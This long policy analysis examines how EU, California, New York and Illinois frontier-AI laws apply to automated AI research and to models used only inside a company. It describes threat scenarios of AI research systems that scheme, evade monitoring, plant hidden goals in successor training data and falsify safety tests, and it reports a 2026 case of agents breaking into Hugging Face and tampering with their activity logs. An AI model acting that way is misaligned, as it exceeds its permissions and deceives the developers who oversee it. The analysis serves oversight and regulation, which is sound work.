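Automated research fits the definition most naturally through the clause about evading control. An AI model doing research would be evading its developer's control if it disabled its monitoring and planted hidden goals in the next model's training data. If the next model then caused a disaster, the developer's use of the first model would have contributed to it. The tampering and the disaster might be a year apart, and the law does not define "incident", but a court could reasonably treat the disaster as the incident and the tampering as one of its causes.

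This clause is narrower than the Code's definition of loss of control, which does not require evasion. For example, a company weakens its oversight when it stops reviewing its models' work, even if the models follow their instructions and evade nothing.

Weaker oversight does matter indirectly. A cyberattack or theft by a model counts under these laws only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the more research a company hands over to AI agents, the more of their conduct will lack that oversight.

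*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. An intrusion that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage is not a catastrophe under the law. It can still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the law defines that risk by what might happen. A developer whose agents have broken out of a test environment has good reason to ask what a more capable model would do in the same position.

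On the most plausible reading, SB 53 covers automated research as a possible cause of certain disasters, not as a danger in itself. The Code treats it in much the same way, but under SB 53 the developer has to make the connection between automated research and those disasters itself.

### The duty to describe thresholds

A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. One is defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers.

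SB 53 lets the developer decide what these thresholds contain. Unlike the Code, it does not require them to be measurable or require the developer to include one that its models have not yet reached. It also does not require a separate threshold for each kind of harm in its definition. A developer could therefore set no threshold for automated research, either explaining that it considers the link to catastrophe too indirect or not mentioning the subject at all.

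One argument for covering automated AI research in the framework rests on another item on the list of ten. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". METR counts automated AI research among the three threats that companies' safety policies most often address. But only six of the twelve policies in its December 2025 comparison covered it, which is weak evidence of a consensus. A developer could also meet this requirement by describing its approach to best practices, without adopting any particular one.

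SB 53 also has no general rule about when a developer must stop. The framework must describe how the developer applies safeguards and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Unlike a signatory of the Code, a California developer that concluded its risks were too high could go ahead unless its own framework ruled this out.

Still, including a threshold has consequences. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with their results. If the framework treats AI research ability as a catastrophic risk, the public should get an update on it with every major release. (Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.)

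### When a developer's own threshold binds it

Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks, which turns a company's own promises into legal duties. Suppose a company promises in its framework that, once its models can do the work of its research staff, an outside evaluator will review the models' activity logs before the company trains another model. If the models reach that level and the company starts the next training run without the review, it has failed to comply with its framework. The state attorney general can then sue, even though SB 53 itself doesn't require the threshold or the review.

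The company might argue that the promise was never legally part of its framework, because the law defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and automated research is not one of those risks. That defence would be awkward if the promise appeared in the framework document itself, but better if it appeared in another policy.

Whether a commitment can be enforced also depends on how firmly the company has worded it. A company that says it "may" consult outside experts does not break a commitment by consulting none. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an early dispute over what a commitment meant. A watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity under that framework. OpenAI disputed the claim and said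 it was confident that it had complied. A threshold that depends on whether progress is "substantially" faster would be even easier for a developer to dispute.

Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any large frontier developer, and far less for the leading companies. The EU's limit is much higher, at 3% of turnover. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a long-running breach might cost several million dollars. Even a fine of that size would hardly deter a company that wanted to start a training run a month early. The company would worry more about a public lawsuit accusing it of breaking its own safety rules.

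Only the attorney general can bring such a case, and only after learning of the breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as equal parts trust in companies to design their own practices and verification by public bodies. The text of the law supports ARI's criticism more than GovAI's description. SB 53 does not require audits or give any agency a power like the European Commission's to evaluate a model for itself. It does require developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, which would help once a case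 had begun.

Whistleblowers may therefore be the most important source of information. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If a company ignores a research threshold in its official framework, an employee can report a clear violation of the law. If the threshold is only in a voluntary policy, the employee would usually have to show the danger to the public, which is much harder. An ordinary research engineer may not qualify for these protections, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

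A developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This rule extends beyond the framework to system cards, risk reports and voluntary policies. If a company falsely announced that it had adopted strict controls on its automated researchers to stop them from escaping, it could face a penalty wherever it made the announcement.

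But the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it covers only statements about catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how difficult a case about the pace of research would be. The public version left out how close the speed-up might be to a factor of two, but it gave the same central estimate as the private version. A court would also have to decide whether a statement about the speed of research counts as a statement about catastrophic risk.

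### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect on January 1. Anthropic said this document would be its framework under the law and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

The compliance framework and the voluntary policy cover different risks. In July 2026, Anthropic said the framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It said the voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development.

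Anthropic therefore names automated research as a subject in its voluntary policy but not in its legal compliance framework. The subject may still come up under the framework's tiers for sabotage and loss of control, and Anthropic would then have to follow their requirements. But the replacement test, the pace test, and the logging and security plans that go with them are part of the voluntary policy. Anthropic was applying that policy when it declared in November that it had met its research threshold. Failing to carry out the logging and security plans would break SB 53 only if the compliance framework contained the same promise.

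Anthropic's treatment of other risks shows the law's effect most clearly. GovAI notes that when Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations. Its compliance framework still covered them in July. Those risks match conduct named in SB 53 and the Code, so Anthropic had a legal reason to keep them somewhere, but it had no comparable reason to put AI research in the binding framework.

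In December, Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". This is true only of commitments in the compliance framework, because the 30-day rule for publishing changes doesn't cover purely voluntary policies. A company could revise a voluntary policy without telling the state. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause from its own voluntary policy the following February, though it did so openly and gave its reasons.

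The attorney general could argue that Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is also a framework under the law, since the definition is broad enough to include its documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. But Anthropic has clearly identified a different document as the one it publishes to comply. A court would probably be reluctant to treat every safety policy as binding, partly because doing so would give companies a reason to stop publishing policies that go beyond the law.

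### OpenAI's and Google's documents

OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it submits under the Code. It covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Unlike Anthropic's lists, it explicitly mentions self-improvement, as one of the ways people could lose control of a model.

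The tiers for loss of control are less specific. They combine a model's general ability to do complex work with its ability to avoid detection, and none mentions AI research. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, which suggests that it regards that part as settled. But its settled measures of self-improvement are the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework.

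| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Second-highest level | High: as much help as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Tier 2: complex work at roughly an expert's level, and reliable evasion of monitoring |
| Highest level | Critical: full automation of AI research, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | Tier 3: better than the best experts at most complex projects, and stealth that monitoring cannot reliably detect |
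| Response | No release at High until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk; a halt to development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 | No | Yes |

Suppose a model makes OpenAI's researchers ten times as productive but is poor at hiding what it does. It would be well past the High level for self-improvement, but under the official framework it appears to remain below Tier 2, because that tier also describes a model that can reliably evade detection. OpenAI could still place the model in Tier 2, since it decides by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This standard lets OpenAI be more cautious than its tiers require, but it also makes it hard for others to show that OpenAI has broken its own rule.

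The promise to halt at the Critical level does not appear in the official framework either. Under that framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI would otherwise stop, but does not quite commit it to stopping.

The official framework and the Preparedness Framework are not completely separate. The official framework describes both as accounts of OpenAI's practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. The attorney general could argue that this reference makes the appendix binding. It would be much harder to argue that a reference to one appendix also makes the self-improvement levels binding. OpenAI describes the official framework as applying the "relevant parts" of its approach to specific legal obligations, so it evidently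 did not intend to include everything.

Google's obligations depend on which document it uses to comply with SB 53. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has critical levels for machine learning R&D. If Google uses that framework, it must do whatever it promises to do at those levels, and the law would cover research ability more firmly at Google than at its two rivals. If Google uses a separate document that covers only the harms the law names, the levels have no more legal force than Anthropic's.

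The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found similar weaknesses across companies. It reported that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. When a law holds companies to their own frameworks, such omissions also reduce what the state can enforce.

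### Revising a threshold or leaving it out

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, and SB 53 sets no standard for a good justification.

Suppose a company's framework requires an outside review once AI doubles the company's pace of research. In May, its staff estimate that the pace has reached 1.9 times the old one. On June 1, the company raises the threshold to three times the old pace. The pace passes double in mid-June, and by July 1 the company has published the change, explaining that doubling proved too hard to measure. The company has followed its framework throughout, because the higher threshold already applied when the pace doubled, but the public may have learned of the change only afterwards. Anthropic's voluntary policy is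 stricter because it requires Anthropic to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

The attorney general could challenge a dishonest justification as a misleading statement, but the justification in the example could be honest. Doubling is hard to measure, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for reconsidering its own threshold. The law improves on a purely voluntary system by preventing a company from ignoring its threshold or changing it in secret for long. However, a company can still move the threshold as its models approach it.

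OpenAI's official framework adds a little internal control. The company's legal department oversees changes to the framework, and the company presents material ones to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Both bodies receive the changes "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to approve them.

Leaving a threshold out is safer still for the company, because a developer that promises a review when AI takes over its research can be sued for skipping it. SB 53 therefore gives cautious companies a reason to keep ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy, or to drop them. Companies also have reasons not to do this. Customers, staff and regulators may expect a serious framework, and a company may want to show that such commitments are workable before lawmakers write their own. But two of the three companies with the most detailed thresholds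 for AI research have put those thresholds in a document other than their official framework.

It is reasonable for companies to have a voluntary policy as well as a binding document. If every ambitious promise became enforceable, companies might publish only the legal minimum, and outsiders would know less about how they manage risk. A voluntary policy also lets a company try out a threshold that may prove unworkable. But these reasons don't justify keeping AI research out of the binding document indefinitely. A company could make a modest promise there, such as publishing a yearly estimate of how much of its research is done by AI, and keep its experimental thresholds in the voluntary policy.

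### Who can update the definitions

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not have to cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so it can lead to changes in which companies and models the law covers but is not designed to add new kinds of harm. The department must also consider recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes, so it could draw attention to automated research in its report, but only the Legislature could then change the definition of "catastrophic risk".

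Automated research does give the department a reason to review the definition of a frontier model, because the faster such research goes, the sooner a fixed threshold for computing power becomes outdated. Suppose automated research makes training ten times as efficient. A model that once required 2 × 10^26 operations would then require 2 × 10^25 and fall below the legal threshold with the same capabilities. The leading companies would probably use the saved computing power to train better models and so stay above the threshold. But another developer could build a model as dangerous as one the law covers today without falling under the law.

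The department must prefer definitions that outsiders can verify and that let companies know in advance whether the law covers them. SB 53 does not apply these criteria to the thresholds that developers set for themselves.

California may go further. On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Mandatory standards could limit developers' freedom to set their own thresholds, but they would help with automated research only if they named it or included a way to measure it.

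### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that made it similar to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

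The amendments replaced the ban on unreasonably risky releases with duties modelled on California's. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in SB 53, so the earlier analysis largely applies here too. A model that builds other models does not pose a catastrophic risk for that reason alone, and a research threshold becomes enforceable if the developer puts it in its official framework. A developer can use the same framework in both states, so a threshold left out in California will probably be left out in New York too.

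The original version would have been somewhat better suited to automated research. It also covered only certain kinds of harm, so it would not have applied to research ability as such. But if a developer's research models had helped build a dangerous successor, the law would have limited the release of that successor, regardless of the developer's own thresholds.

New York's main advantage is that its amended act creates a regulator, an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can issue regulations and will publish annual reports. It could use these powers to ask for clearer information about how developers assess loss of control, including the role of automated research. It probably could not add automated research to the definition of catastrophic risk, because a regulator cannot normally rewrite the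 statute it carries out.

The penalties are also a little higher. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The higher figure matters most for a company that repeatedly ignores its own framework, but it is still much smaller than the EU's fines.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

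The resemblance fits a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding bills had failed to gain support, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This helps explain why automated research has an uncertain place in state law, since companies had largely agreed to cover weapons and cyberattacks in their frameworks, but not AI research. Laws based on common practice will tend to include such a risk late. If a third state adopts the same design, it adds an enforcer but not necessarily a new threshold.

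## Models used only inside the company

A company can use a new model for AI research months before selling it, or without ever selling it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 about six months before the public did, and Anthropic's staff used early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives these examples and cites METR's estimate from spring 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

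A law that applies only once a model is sold can come too late for automated AI research, because the company itself is the user. By the time it releases a model, that model may have written much of the code for its successor. Starting at the point of sale is often early enough for products whose harm comes from customers using them.

### When the EU's duties begin

The AI Act mainly regulates what companies put on the market. Under Article 2(1)(a), it applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. It also applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the EU. (A system is a model together with the software and tools that let it act.) A company can put a system into service for its own use, but Article 2 has no equivalent for a model on its own. Four other provisions exclude some research or internal work:

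- Article 3(63) leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose model any model that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market.
- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the company markets it or puts it into service.
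- Recital 97 exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

Article 55, however, suggests that companies have duties before they release a model. It requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development and use as well as from its release. Development comes before release, so this wording would make little sense if companies could ignore every risk until then.

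On the narrow reading, the duties begin only when a company places a model on the market, so the Act does not cover a model used only inside the company. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), published days after the Code, took this view and concluded that the Code does not cover models trained and used exclusively for internal AI research. It called this a crucial gap in addressing loss of control. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, finds the same gap in the Act's definitions of "model", "provider" and "placing on the market".

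On the lifecycle reading, once a company releases a model, its duties also cover the period when the model was being developed. The Code supports this reading by requiring signatories to assess risks along the entire model lifecycle, including before release. Measure 4.2 also makes acceptable risk a condition for developing or using a model, as well as for selling it. A signatory that plans to sell a model should therefore assess it before using it to do research, because starting the assessment just before release is too late to comply fully.

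The lifecycle reading does not extend Article 55 to a model that the company never releases. Suppose a company uses model A only for research, has it build model B, and sells only B. Article 55 does not apply to A on either reading, because A never reaches the market. The company must still assess the risks from developing B, including the risk that A tampered with B's training data. But the AI Office might not learn about A until the company is ready to sell B.

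### Whether internal use can count as release

Pistillo's argument would also cover model A. To do useful research, a model needs computing power, access to the company's code, and tools for running experiments. A company that supplies these has built the model into an AI system, and it arguably puts that system into service when it lets its staff use it. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Article 55 would then apply even if no customer ever used the model.

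The main obstacle is the exemption for purely internal processes in the same recital. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market, but recital 97 probably limits that example to internal processes that are essential to a product or affect people's rights.

The legal case for covering an internal model depends partly on whether the AI research it is used for is essential to a product. A company whose staff use a model to tidy up code could easily have built its next product without it, but this would be much harder to argue if its models did most of the work of building that product. The legal case therefore gets stronger as the company automates more of its research, which also increases the risk.

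The exemption for scientific research is probably less of an obstacle. It applies only where research is the sole purpose, and recital 25 distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. To draw the boundary, Pistillo turns to the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific, and scaling up production as product-oriented. By analogy, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study how it fails would be scientific, while making chips run more efficiently for the next commercial model would be product-oriented. Pistillo admits that the analogy is imperfect, because some pure science is done on a huge scale (at the Large Hadron Collider, for instance) and basic findings often end up in products.

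Under the Act, a system counts as put into service for a company's own use only if that use is in the EU, and most leading companies do their research elsewhere. However, Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so Pistillo suggests that it could apply if an American company shared its automated researchers' results with staff in a European office. The company could presumably avoid this by keeping both the system and its results out of that office until release.

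Pistillo concludes that the question remains open. The lifecycle reading fits Article 55 and the Code better than the narrow reading when a company later sells the model. If the company never sells it, the company has the stronger textual argument, at least while people still do much of the research.

### California's duties before release

SB 53 is much clearer about unreleased models. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the computing threshold. Three of the ten subjects in a large developer's framework, in the text reproduced by AGORA, deal with models before release:

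- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally";
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering;
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms.

The last of these is the most relevant to automated research, since a model that helps run a company's training and testing has many opportunities to get around oversight. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) attributes the provision to growing concern about AI systems that evade the controls meant to govern them.

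As with thresholds, the law leaves the specifics to the company. It does not require a particular test before internal use begins or define "extensively", so a company could let fifty researchers try a new model for a month and reasonably call that a pilot rather than extensive use. But once the company has promised a review in its framework, it must carry out that review, even if it never sells the model.

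### What the quarterly summary would tell the state

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies OES in writing of another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain. A developer does not have to list its internal models, say what they do, or estimate how much of its research they carry out. Because the summary covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines by specific kinds of disaster, a developer has to mention automated research only where its own assessment links that research to catastrophic risk. A company whose models ran nearly all of its research could truthfully write that it had tested them, that they could not reliably evade its monitoring, and that it judged the risk to be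 low.

If the company's assessment had found that its staff could no longer check most of the models' work, a summary that omitted this could be materially misleading, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. But someone would first have to notice the omission, and SB 53 gives OES no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only OES staff with a specific need to know may see reports on internal use. OES will publish an annual report from January 2027, but it is required to cover safety incidents, not these summaries.

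An earlier draft would have made much of this public. Amendments in September 2025 removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules and substituted confidential summaries, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025). Three industry groups still objected that a three-month schedule was unnecessary and that hackers or foreign governments might steal the information from OES.

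The security concern is reasonable for a description of how a model got past a company's monitors. It is much weaker for a figure such as the share of research that AI leads, which Anthropic has already published for its own work. A summary limited to a few such figures would help the state understand automation better than a long account of the company's procedures would, and it would contain less information that could be stolen.

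### New York and Illinois

A framework that covers internal use under California's law should largely satisfy New York's amended RAISE Act too. The biggest difference is how quickly developers must report a safety incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The amended act keeps the 72-hour limit. New York's new office could also use its regulations to ask for more detail about internal use.

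Huxiu notes that Illinois's law lists development among the activities that trigger regulation. But the law's main disclosure duties, like California's, depend on a company making its model available to others.

### One model, ten weeks

In a hypothetical case, a large developer finishes training a model on February 1, 2027, and sends California its regular summary the same day. On February 8 the company starts using the model for AI research. On March 1 the model deceives the company's monitors during ordinary work. The deception hurts nobody, but it shows that the risk of a catastrophe is materially higher than the company had thought. The company releases the model on April 19, ten weeks after the research began.

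| Date | EU, narrow reading | EU, lifecycle reading | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1: training ends | No duty to assess risk yet | The company should already be assessing risk | The framework applies, including its protections for unreleased weights |
| February 8: research begins | Still no duty | The company should first have judged the risk acceptable | The company must first do any review its framework requires |
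| March 1: the model deceives its monitors | No report due | Probably no report due, because there was no serious harm | Report due within 15 days of discovery, by March 16 if the company notices at once |
| April 19: release | All duties apply; the Model Report is due before release | The same | Public transparency report due by release |
| May 1: next regular summary | – | – | The summary covers internal-use assessments since February |

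In New York, the framework duties would apply on the same days, and the company would have to report the deception by March 4. In the EU, Article 52 also requires a company that plans to sell a model to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the EU's computing threshold, usually before training ends. The AI Office would then know that the model existed, but not that it was doing research.

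California would receive its first regular summary covering the model's research 82 days after that research began and 12 days after the model's public release. The default interval between summaries is longer than the period of internal use. SB 53 calls for written updates "as appropriate", so a careful company might report sooner, but the company decides what is appropriate. Without the incident in March, the company could comply with SB 53 and still tell the state nothing about this model until after release.

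If the company decided in April to keep the model for itself, California's framework and summary duties would still apply. The company would not have to publish a transparency report, because SB 53 requires one only when a developer makes a model available to others, and giving outside evaluators access does not count. In the EU, Article 55 would apply only if an argument like Pistillo's succeeded.

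The neat sequence in the table also makes the rules look better than they are. Anthropic's early use of Opus 4.6 shows that research use can begin before training ends. California's definition covers this fairly well, since an unfinished version counts as a frontier model once its training has passed the computing threshold. In the EU, the company could argue that it was still developing the model and that Article 2(8) exempted the work.

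### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their models' cyber abilities with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, much of the activity came from a highly capable research model that the company kept for internal use, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's agents had already begun to communicate with one another in unexpected ways in May.

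The public first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack; OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents, according to IFP.

According to Pho, California took the position that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

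There was a case for reporting under that fourth category, because the agents tried to tamper with the records of their actions and OpenAI had designed the tests to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test encourages a model to conceal its actions, and that a break-in on this scale did not show a materially higher risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. Both views are defensible. That ambiguity is a flaw in the reporting rule, because a company with 15 days to decide whether it must report will tend to prefer the view that lets it stay silent.

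Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned in October 2025 that the change, while reducing the burden on companies, might leave governments less able to deal with future harms. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists better reporting of serious incidents among the work California still has to do.

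OpenAI filed a serious incident report in the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the EU AI Act required the report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A duty to report is easier to argue for here because the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. If only the internal model had been involved, the argument would have depended on showing that the Act covers an unreleased model.

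The Act also does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). After a separate OpenAI incident known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had sent no formal report. The Code gives signatories between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on severity, and its examples include deaths, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and major cybersecurity breaches.

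Although these questions remain unsettled, the Commission confirmed in late August that it had begun sending formal requests for information. By October these included questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers unreleased models. The requests do not prove that it does, because both companies sell models in the EU and the Office can ask how they secure and monitor those models without first settling that question.

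### Anthropic's 14-day wait

None of these laws requires a company to wait between finishing a model and using it for research. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as a voluntary experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI more capable.

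In the ten-week example, a wait that began when training ended would move the start of such research from February 8 to February 15. Evaluators would have an extra week to look for hidden goals or signs of sabotage before the model could affect its successor. Two weeks may be too short to catch problems that appear only in prolonged use. The wait would also be less useful if researchers could work with unfinished versions in the meantime.

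Anthropic can end the experiment at any time. If it wrote the 14-day wait into its Frontier Compliance Framework as a measure against catastrophic risk, SB 53 would require it to follow that rule until it revised the framework.

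## Which self-improvement risks the binding rules reach

Automated research could do harm if defences fall behind, an AI system works against its developer, or one company pulls far ahead. The rules treat these dangers very differently, as three hypothetical cases show. Each involves a large developer that has signed the EU Code and is subject to the California and New York laws.

The two state laws give nearly the same results. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that they require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk. One difference is that the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York, so a company could avoid the act for a model it uses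 only internally by keeping that model out of the state.

### Case A: faster progress under close supervision

Suppose a company's AI agents do most of its research. People check the work, the agents follow instructions, and nobody finds any sign of deception. The company's rate of progress triples, so its models are four months, rather than 12, from being able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

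How much time defenders lose as a result depends on whether the company's rivals speed up too. Suppose open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If rivals speed up and keep that gap, anyone will be able to download a model with this ability in eight months instead of 16, which halves the time to prepare vaccines. If rivals continue at the old pace, open models will still take 16 months to gain the ability, and until then the danger comes mainly from misuse or theft of the company's own model. IFP describes a more extreme version, in which jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos brought in cyber abilities arrive weekly or daily.

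The Code does not list fast progress as a risk, but it does list weapons and cyber offence, so the virus-capable model would go through the full process of assessment, tiers and safeguards before release.

Some of the Code's provisions apply earlier. The company must forecast when its models will exceed the highest weapons tier they have reached so far. If it had forecast 12 months and its research then tripled in speed, it would have to shorten the forecast to about four months to keep its framework up to date, and send the updated framework to the AI Office. Measure 7.5 also requires the company to tell the Office about material changes in the risk landscape that result from developing or using a model. Samwald and colleagues' examples are technical, such as a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency. A model that triples the speed of research arguably counts as well, although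 the Code does not state this.

The company should also consider the pace of research when it judges the risk. The Code lists the balance between offence and defence as a source of risk, and the safety margin must allow for improvements in capability after an assessment. In the recitals, signatories accept that they should consider the trajectory of model research and development when identifying risks. A careful company would therefore be slower to accept the risk from a virus-capable model if vaccines were still years away.

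Even so, these duties concern the company's own models. The Code does not require anyone to slow the research or warn vaccine makers, and the AI Office must handle the forecast under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

The state laws do not require a forecast. A company mainly has to address the danger once a later model could give expert help with a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and it sets its own threshold for that ability. ARI points out that SB 53 does not require a company to mitigate a substantial catastrophic risk even after finding one in a model already in use. The company would have to apply only the safeguards promised in its framework, and by then little time might be left to prepare defences.

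### Case B: an AI researcher that sabotages its successor

In the second case, the AI system doing the research has goals its developers did not intend. It alters the training data so that the next model will share those goals, then falsifies a safety experiment so that nobody notices.

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes how such a case might unfold. It assumes that the company uses the system for AI research and that the system is highly capable and schemes, meaning it covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's. It does not assume that the system does everything perfectly or escapes detection. A company might use such a system without knowing that it schemes, because a scheming system hides its intentions.

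This case fits the Code best, because the Code requires the company to assess loss of control and lists AI that builds other models as one of the causes. The company's risk tier for loss of control need not measure research ability, but the company could hardly avoid examining the successor for hidden goals.

The Code also makes it harder for the research system to corrupt that examination. The company must use testing methods that reduce the chance that the successor deceives its testers. It must either involve independent outside evaluators or show the AI Office that it met one of the conditions for not using them. It must also give the Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

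Five samples would not catch much. If the research system had falsified one in every hundred records, the chance of finding at least one false record among five would be

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%.

With 300 samples, the chance would rise to about 95%. The Office can ask for more samples, but someone would still have to recognise a false record, and the company would have to make sure the research system did not choose the samples.

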